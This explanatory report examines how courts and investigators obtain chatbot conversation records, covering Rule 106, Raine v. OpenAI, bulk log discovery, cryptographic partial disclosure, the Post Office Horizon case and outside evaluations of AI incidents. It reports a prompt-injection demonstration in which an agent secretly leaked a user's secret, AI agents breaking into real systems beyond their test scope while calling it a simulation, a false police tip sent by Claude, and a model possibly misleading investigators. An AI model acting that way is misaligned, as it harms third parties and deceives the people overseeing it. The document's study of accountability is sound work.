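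A Munich court held Google liable for false statements in its AI summaries after two publishers sued. Google planned to appeal and said the case concerned narrow, specific errors rather than how the feature basically works, according to Tech Help Canada's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. Even if the errors were as unusual as Google suggests, the publishers had warned the company about them earlier in the year and it had not corrected them, as ASIS International (2026) reports. A company's failure to correct a falsehood after such a warning can be evidence of fault, however rarely its system makes mistakes about anyone else.

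## How much of the conversation has to be disclosed

A dispute over two messages can expose months of private conversation. In the dosage case, the user's claim concerns one question and one reply, but in the same conversation she may have discussed her marriage, her debts and an illness she has told nobody about. She would like to disclose only the one exchange. The developer may object, perhaps correctly, that the rest of the conversation changes what the exchange means. Nobody can tell whether a withheld message matters without reading it, and usually only the parties have read it.

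How much a user has to disclose depends partly on what she claims. If she says the chatbot gave her a wrong dose, the rest of the conversation matters only where it changes the meaning of her question or the chatbot's answer. If she says it made her dependent on it over six months, nearly every message is relevant. The families who asked the San Francisco Superior Court to group their cases against OpenAI made this second kind of claim, which no single screenshot could prove. They alleged that ChatGPT fostered "harmful psychological dependency" through features such as a memory for intimate details.

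### Rule 106

American federal courts deal with selective quotation through Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. When one party introduces part of a statement, the opponent can insist that the jury hear, at the same time, any other part or any other statement that it should in fairness consider alongside it. Otherwise, jurors who hear "take 40 mg" on Monday may make up their minds before the developer presents its evidence on Thursday. Since December 2023, the opponent can introduce the missing part even if it would otherwise be inadmissible hearsay (roughly, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true).

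The rule doesn't let the developer bring in the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 60 messages and the user introduces the last two as evidence. In message 12 she wrote that she was asking on behalf of a character in a novel, and in message 58 the chatbot told her to check any figure with a pharmacist. The developer could insist on including both of these messages. It could not use the rule to bring in 20 messages about her divorce, because they don't change the meaning of the reply she introduced.

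*Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988) arose from the fatal crash of a Navy training plane. The husband of the instructor who died had written to the investigator, arguing that the engine had lost power. At trial, the manufacturer's lawyers asked him about passages in the letter that seemed to blame the pilots, and the judge stopped him from explaining the letter's overall argument. The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to stop him, because doing so gave the jury a distorted picture of the letter.

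The Court reached that result through the ordinary relevance rules and found it unnecessary to interpret Rule 106. This could matter for chatbots. Courts generally hold that a machine's output is not a "statement" under the hearsay rules, because no person made it, so a lawyer might argue that Rule 106 doesn't cover a chatbot's reply either. Even if that argument succeeded, a court could still admit the missing messages under the relevance rules.

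The rule helps only a party that knows something is missing. It therefore helps the developer of a hosted chatbot, which can read the whole conversation, more than a user who is shown a single entry from the system record that favours the developer.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. California's state courts have their own completeness rule. If one side offers part of a conversation as evidence, the other side may ask about the whole of that conversation "on the same subject".

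*Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) describes what the parents took from their son Adam's chats. Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for homework and practical questions, and later began to talk about his mental health. He mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt, and that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

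OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death (Claims Journal, 2025). The company counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted. He had also told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) described the parents' extracts as "selective portions of his chats that require more context".

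The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing. He said OpenAI blamed everyone else, including Adam, for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". According to Storyboard18, he also said the response did not address the family's main concerns.

The two sides' numbers could all be correct. A reply that recommends a suicide helpline probably mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the same replies as the 100 directions to seek help. If all 377 flagged messages were Adam's and each of the 100 directions answered a different one, 277 flagged messages would have received no direction to seek help. The counts also leave out what else each reply contained, and ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline and encouraged him in the same message. They also leave out timing, and 100 directions spread over the whole period would mean something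 different from 100 in the first few weeks.

Someone could settle this by reading every message about suicide and recording its date, whether the reply directed him to help, and what else the reply did. They could then publish the totals without publishing any of the chats.

The additional context helps both sides. Adam's account of his earlier suicidal thoughts supports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT did not cause his death, but it also supports the family's argument that the system had ample warning of how vulnerable he was.

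OpenAI wanted the transcripts read in full but submitted them under seal, so the judge could read them and the public could not. It said it wanted to limit the sensitive evidence it cited in public. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep part of the transcripts sealed and let the public see most of them, and OpenAI agreed to follow the court's decision. A court can require a complete record without making all of it public, and the dispute over sealing the Tumbler Ridge chats was only about what to make public.

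The Raines' case is now part of the grouped proceedings that they opposed joining. Lanier Law Firm's undated announcement, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, puts the number of grouped suits at 19. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still pursuing their claims in San Francisco. No court appears to have ruled yet on whose reading of Adam's chats is right.

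Counting words is a common way to summarise a long conversation. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. How much the count proves depends on how long the sessions were and whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept bringing up the subject.

### Twenty million strangers' conversations

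In the news organisations' copyright case against OpenAI, the conversations belong to users who are not parties to the case. The news organisations suspected that users who had asked ChatGPT for paywalled articles would be especially likely to delete their chats. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, but not Enterprise or university accounts. OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended that September, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

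National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the next dispute, which was over how many chats OpenAI had to hand over. In July 2025 the news organisations asked the court for a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other private information removed, and the news organisations accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the 20 million and produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. The next day the plaintiffs asked the court to order the full sample.

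Judge Wang did so on 7 November. She found that even chats unconnected to the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant, because OpenAI was arguing that its use of the articles was fair. She relied on three safeguards for users' privacy:

- The sample contained 20 million logs out of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps.
- OpenAI would remove identifying details.
- A protective order already restricted how the parties could use what they received.

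OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider the disclosure of 20 million ChatGPT logs. She refused on 2 December because the company had offered no new facts and had not shown how users were still at risk despite the protections in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

Judge Sidney Stein upheld Judge Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI argued that she should have chosen the least burdensome method, but he found no authority that required her to. OpenAI also cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, in which an appeals court had given privacy more weight. He replied that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, and that nobody disputed the company's right to store them. His review was limited to whether her rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal, so he did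 not weigh privacy against relevance from scratch.

OpenAI's search would have exposed far fewer people. But as National Law Review points out, if one party controls the search tool and decides what counts as a match, the other cannot check whether the results are complete. For example, a search for distinctive phrases from an article would miss a close paraphrase.

Someone could test such a search by reading a random selection of the chats it rejected. If 3,000 rejected chats contained nothing relevant, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all the rejected chats were relevant. In a sample of 20 million, the search could still have missed nearly 20,000 chats. Lowering that limit to 2,000 would require reading about 30,000 rejected chats. A neutral expert could do this work, so that one person would read strangers' conversations instead of the opposing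 legal team.

Any one conversation was unlikely to be in the sample, but a person with many conversations was more likely to have at least one included. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and chose the sample at random, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 conversations would have had a 39 per cent chance that at least one was selected. Under the original request for 120 million conversations, that chance would have been 95 per cent.

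Removing names offers incomplete protection too. A user may mention her street, her employer and a rare disease in one message, and software that deletes names and phone numbers may leave enough for a colleague to recognise her. National Law Review says de-identification reduces the risk but does not guarantee anonymity. The users also had little say in what was disclosed. OpenAI argued for their privacy, which suited its own interest in producing fewer chats. If it had preferred to produce everything, nobody would have objected on the users' behalf.

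The rulings could help a user who has to prove how often a chatbot makes a mistake. The dosage user might ask for a de-identified sample of other people's questions about the same medicine. The developer could not refuse simply because most of the replies were safe, since the safe replies are needed to calculate the error rate. But health questions are among the most private that people ask. If the developer still has the original model, an expert could estimate the error rate by running test questions, without reading anyone's chats, and a court should normally try that first. The court would need real conversations only if the error depended on how people phrase their questions, or if the model no longer existed.

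De-identifying chat logs does not protect a user's privacy when everyone involved in the case knows whose chats they are. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to give the man's chat logs to her lawyers within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A court can still limit who reads such logs and which subjects and dates the disclosure covers.

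### Proving that a fragment belongs to a whole

Cryptography can let a user disclose part of a conversation and prove that it comes from a larger one. Suppose a conversation has eight numbered messages. When it ends, the developer's software arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root and the message count. If the user later wants to show only her question and the reply, messages 5 and 6, she supplies both, plus one hash covering messages 1 to 4 and another covering 7 and 8. The court uses these to recompute the root and then checks the signature.

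The court now knows that messages 5 and 6 are genuine and adjacent, and that the user has hidden four messages before them and two after. If the developer argues that message 3 changes the meaning, the user can reveal it and prove in the same way that it belongs to the conversation, while keeping the other five hidden. Each message needs its own nonce so that no one can work out the hidden messages by guessing.

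Redactable signatures, which cryptographers have studied for more than 20 years, work on a similar principle. The holder of a signed document can remove parts of it without invalidating the signature. Some versions also let the holder hide that anything was removed, so a scheme used for evidence should leave a visible mark wherever something is missing.

Someone who receives a shared copy under VCT, the scheme for signing a whole account, probably could not tell from the copy alone that the user had left out some turns. In the design that Xing and colleagues describe, the user's and server's signatures prove only that the selected exchanges are genuine and in order. A chain of exchanges 2 and 9 would be as valid as a chain of exchanges 2 to 9. The times might give the recipient a clue, but a gap of 40 minutes could also mean that the user took a break.

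The server helps make the copy, so the developer could compare it with the original. That helps only if the recipient trusts the developer to report any gaps. The remedy is for both sides to also sign each exchange's position in the original conversation and the conversation's total length. The user would lose a little privacy, because the recipient would learn how long the conversation was.

Even a complete record of which messages were withheld can't show whether they matter. Six hidden messages might contain either the user's medical history or her instruction to write dialogue for a careless doctor. A neutral expert could read the whole conversation in confidence and tell the court only whether the hidden messages change the meaning of the disclosed ones. American judges already appoint special masters to review sensitive documents, so courts would not need a new institution for this.

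The expert's judgement can be wrong, and a party can't easily challenge a conclusion about messages it has never seen. This is less serious in a suit against the developer, because the developer has usually read the whole conversation, and both it and the user can tell the expert which undisclosed messages they consider important. For a conversation as long as Adam Raine's, two experts could classify the same sample of replies separately and report how often they disagreed. If one found that a reply discouraged him from seeking help and the other that it sympathised with him, the court would need to read that reply itself.

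### Confine or declare

The provider also discloses parts of conversations, for example when an agent sends a search query to another company or when staff review a flagged chat. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for these disclosures called "confine or declare". Anything derived from a user's data stays inside a protected system by default. It can leave only after the system has recorded, in a log the user can inspect, exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why.

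Their prototype, CORDE, runs the model in secure hardware that prevents even the machine's operator from reading its memory. It works as follows:

1. The agent needs to send something out, such as a web search based on the user's question.
2. The software sends a record of the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a separate log, which also runs in secure hardware.
3. The log gives the record the next number in that user's series, stores it and confirms.
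4. Only then can the data leave. If the log doesn't confirm, nothing goes out.

When the user asks for her records, the log signs the latest record number and a fresh nonce from her device. If that number is 30, she should receive records 1 to 30, so she would notice if record 17 were missing. The provider also can't keep one log for its real disclosures and show her another, because her device checks that the model's software and the records she receives are tied to the same log.

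Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with an invented secret. A user told an agent a confidential reference number and asked the agent not to share it. Later she asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention doing so. The agent obeyed, and its reply contained only the opening hours, so a user with only the transcript would have had no sign that anything had gone wrong. The log, however, recorded the outgoing request, including the number.

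She could then complain without revealing the secret again. Her report to the provider named the conversation and the suspicious address but blacked out the number. A second AI agent read the saved messages inside the protected system and traced the leak to the instruction on the web page. Its report left out the secret, and the system logged the report before releasing it, so the provider learned what had caused the leak without reading the conversation.

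This is a promising way to investigate thoroughly while disclosing as little as possible, but the provider is still investigating itself, since it chose the investigating agent and wrote its instructions. It was also a single demonstration, and a language model can misread a log. An independent investigator would want to choose the model and the instructions, and to read the underlying messages if the user agreed.

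In 723 tasks in which agents used simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify, logging raised the average time per task only from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached those services matched a record in the log. The system still relies on the hardware makers and on someone competent having checked the software. Its designers assume that a provider won't cheat if users could notice, and they don't address what recipients do with the data. A crash could also make the records inaccessible, although the user would see that they were missing.

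CORDE would not settle the dosage dispute. A private reply to the user doesn't count as a disclosure, so the log would contain neither the 40 mg reply nor the 4 mg one, and she would still need a signed transcript. CORDE would be more useful in a dispute over an unauthorised purchase, where the agent must send something to a shop. It could also show what the company knew, because if a safety system inside the protected area had sent staff a warning about a user, the log would record its contents.

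If ChatGPT had worked like this, handing over 20 million chats would have created a record for each user whose words OpenAI disclosed. Those users could have found out that the court's order affected them, though they could not have stopped it.

### What the developer should disclose

Minimal disclosure protects a user's privacy. A developer has different reasons for secrecy, some of them good. Publishing a safety filter's rules could help people evade it, a system prompt may contain work that competitors would copy, and server logs contain other customers' data. Even so, the question in dispute should determine how much the developer reveals, and an item's secrecy should mainly affect who sees it.

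| Question in the dosage case | The least that could answer it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did the service send 40 mg? | Every reply generated for that question, with times and identifiers | The system prompt, the filters and other conversations |
| Did a filter notice the danger? | The filter's scores for the exchange, the level that triggers action, and what the system did | How the filter calculates its scores |
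| Did hidden instructions cause the error? | The whole system prompt, for an expert, and the relevant passages, for the user | The rest of the prompt |
| How often does the error occur? | The results of an expert's test runs, including the number of runs | The model's weights and other users' chats |
| Did the company already know? | Earlier complaints and staff notes about the same error | The names of the people who complained |

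The expert needs the whole system prompt because an instruction that seems unrelated can affect an answer. An instruction to keep replies under 20 words doesn't mention medicine, but it could explain why an answer left out a warning. If the developer sent only the passages that contained the word "dose", neither the user nor the court would learn of that instruction.

The developer should also indicate what it has left out. In American lawsuits, a party that withholds a document as privileged must normally describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim of privilege. A developer could do the same for the system record by listing each withheld item with its date, type and the reason for withholding it. An entry such as "safety score, 3 March, 14:02, withheld to protect the filter" would let the user know that a score exists while revealing almost nothing about the filter.

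A developer may have to disclose more depending on the defence it chooses. National Law Review draws this lesson from the copyright case, where OpenAI's fair use argument helped make unrelated chats relevant. If the developer in the dosage case says only that its log shows 4 mg, the log entry and its history may be enough. If it says that the error is too rare for a careful company to have caught, it should disclose its tests and earlier complaints. If it shows the court a low safety score for one message to prove that nothing looked dangerous, the user should get the scores for the messages before and after it.

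## Investigations by developers, outside evaluators and public authorities

Even if the developer hands over its filter scores and test results, the dosage user still needs someone to interpret them, and an expert may cost more than her claim is worth. A central investigator could do this at someone else's expense. The developer's own staff, an outside evaluator or a public authority could investigate, but they differ in what they can see and in who can edit their conclusions.

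### The case for a central investigation

A central investigator can find victims who don't know about each other. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about the same medicine and one in 1,000 is told the wrong dose. If five of those 100 people complain, each can describe one bad reply. Five separate lawsuits would probably never reach the other 95, but an investigator with all the logs can look for them, warn them and work out how often the error occurs.

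The investigator can also experiment on the original system. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. To find out why the models kept going, Anthropic restarted them from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence they saw and compared what they did next. Clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and a lawyer with only the transcript might have accepted that as the explanation.

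An injured person also could not carry out a search as large as Anthropic's. Its staff scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan had picked out.

All this supports having someone with full access do the search, but not necessarily the developer. Unlike the referee in Block and Parker's experiment, the developer has a stake in the result.

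### The Post Office and the Horizon logs

For more than a decade, the British Post Office investigated losses that may have been errors in its own accounting system, Horizon, which it began installing in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office made them repay shortfalls they could not explain. It could also prosecute them, because English law allows private prosecutions, so the same organisation was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of those cases.

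Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the detailed audit logs. A sub-postmaster could print reports in the branch, but these covered a limited period and did not show what Fujitsu's staff had done. The Post Office had to request extracts from Fujitsu, and its contract limited how many it could get each year without paying more. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

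Many sub-postmasters recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. Yet in 2010 Post Office staff met Fujitsu staff to discuss a fault that had affected about 60 branches. The meeting notes record a worry that branches that learned of the fault could blame Horizon for later shortfalls, and that it might affect ongoing court cases. A central investigator can compare many users' cases, but it may not share what it finds if it has a stake in the outcome.

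Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, was one of those prosecuted. The Post Office charged her with theft although its own investigator had reported that he could find no evidence of it. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid the theft charge. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found nothing to suggest that anyone had obtained the detailed audit data for her case. It quashed her conviction and 38 others. It also criticised the Post Office for treating a Horizon shortfall as a proven loss, which left the accused to show that no money was missing.

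Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered it burdensome and poorly suited to finding real errors. Courts went back to presuming that a computer works properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. If the accused produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

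The presumption that a computer was working properly sounds fair when the accused can examine it. The evidence a sub-postmaster needed to challenge that presumption was in Fujitsu's error records, but without a specific reason to doubt Horizon, she had trouble persuading anyone to hand them over.

Civil defendants could face a similar problem even without a presumption about computers. Lee Castleton disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 at his branch in Bridlington and represented himself at trial. In 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to show the accounts were wrong because he had signed them. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

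Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining Post Office Horizon convictions in 2024 but kept the legal presumption that computers work correctly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. The ministry wanted to treat the output of complex software differently from everyday digital material such as text messages. Its call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, covered only criminal cases, so a resulting reform might not help a user suing over a wrong dose.

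In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), Marshall and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, suggested that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults and how its operators handle them. If those documents raise doubts, that party should have to prove the record reliable. This proposal would fit AI disputes well. A developer that offered a log showing 4 mg, for example, would have to disclose any known faults in its logging, so the user would not have to find them.

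Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, an outside firm of forensic accountants, in 2012. In its interim report the next year, Second Sight described faults that had affected branches, although it had so far found no system-wide problem. The firm later complained that the Post Office was withholding documents, including prosecution files. In March 2015 the Post Office ended Second Sight's contract while the firm was completing its final report.

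The comparison is limited because an AI developer usually isn't accusing its users of crimes, and Horizon's faults were ordinary software errors that an expert could trace. But a developer that checks its own log after a complaint also holds private evidence and has a stake in the answer. Second Sight's experience is a reason to ask what terms an AI company sets for the outside investigators it invites.

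### OpenAI and METR

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI investigated, and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI published 37 pages and the two outside groups published 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

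METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of an outside investigation at OpenAI. Two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested, about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They excluded the questions that someone seeking damages would probably most want answered: whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective, how far the security breach went and how well OpenAI had investigated itself.

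The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out limitations in this selection, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. To test whether the new set was complete, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

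A user with an old export could have an expert run a small version of this test. The expert would pick 100 messages from the export at random and look for them in the developer's log. If all 100 were there, the expert could be 95 per cent confident that the log was missing less than 3 per cent of the messages in the export.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also used by about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. METR found errors in this analysis and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. Delegating saved a lot of time, but a court would want an unrelated model or a person to check the important passages.

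OpenAI had considerable influence over METR's published report. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. After further feedback from OpenAI, the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

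METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. They had also influenced its earlier work on the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it offered companies a "silent exit option". Such pressure can matter even if no finding is altered, because an investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to accept narrow questions.

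OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access.

### How Anthropic revised its own findings

Anthropic published its first account of its incidents quickly, and the account was partly wrong. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported break-ins at three organisations. It called them closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, classed the behaviour as misaligned, and regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

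The first search also missed an incident because it covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set from runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Preparing for METR's inquiry therefore improved the internal investigation before METR had read any of the transcripts.

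The September assessment is good evidence that a developer can investigate itself honestly. Anthropic replaced a flattering explanation with a less favourable one and published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. It also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. But outsiders had no way to find the January incident. Anthropic notified everyone affected, but its staff found that incident only in August, so it could not have told the organisation attacked in January until about seven months later.

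### When those affected found out

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. The company called the impact minimal. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam, so Anthropic was probably right about the impact. But it needed the police to confirm this, because it could not tell from its own records whether a detective had followed up the tip.

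Australia's government waited longer, learning in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

If a developer is slow to report a breach, the affected organisation may lose its own evidence. A portal that keeps access logs for 60 days will have deleted its June logs by the end of August, so an official who hears about the breach in September must rely on the developer's account of what its agent opened. Companies need time to confirm an incident, but they could first send a short warning asking the affected organisation to save its logs, and explain the details later.

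### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to benefit from that conclusion, but the break-in did involve a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

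Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions.

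OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September, but the agreements that followed were narrower. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

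| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use |
| People and time | Six staff | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI must approve | Six staff for four months |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto conclusions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
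| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another condition of Apollo's agreement. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. The condition guards against publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the use of its employees' statements as evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

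METR's assessment at OpenAI will cover misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

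Even though METR had broader access at Anthropic, readers of its report could check little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, includes METR's highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed important evidence that it could discuss and important evidence that it could not.

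An evaluator's right to publish an unwelcome conclusion has value. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but disagreed about a warning threshold, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. A company with a veto over publication could have kept that disagreement private.

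Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, warns against this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements whose basis they can't see, partly because they have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. The objection is weaker for a question such as whether a log contains 40 mg or 4 mg, because two experts given the same files should agree.

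Payment also raises a question about independence. OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's work but pays it no fee. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

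None of these agreements provides an investigator for the dosage user. The evaluators study whether models deceive, evade controls or speed up research, and the agreements do not have them take complaints. They could still help her indirectly, because a court that needed someone to examine a developer's logs would find people among them with relevant experience, including in asking for a better dataset.

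### What the law lets public authorities demand

Public authorities can investigate without a developer's invitation, but most of the new AI laws leave the first step to the developer. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten if someone has died. The provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The authority can obtain the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code.

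The definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, so a single poisoning could qualify. The difficulty for the user is that the Act treats some medical software as high-risk, but a general chatbot that answers a medical question would usually fall outside that category. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s account of the Digital Omnibus, the amending law.

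A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers are closer to inquisitorial procedure than any of the others described here.

A user who believes someone has broken the EU AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority and attach her transcript. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't oblige it to investigate her case or give her a right to read the file. If her complaint concerns the handling of her personal data, she may do better with a data protection authority. Under the GDPR, that authority must examine her complaint as far as appropriate and tell her about its progress or outcome within three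 months, and she can go to court if it doesn't. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is using similar powers and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

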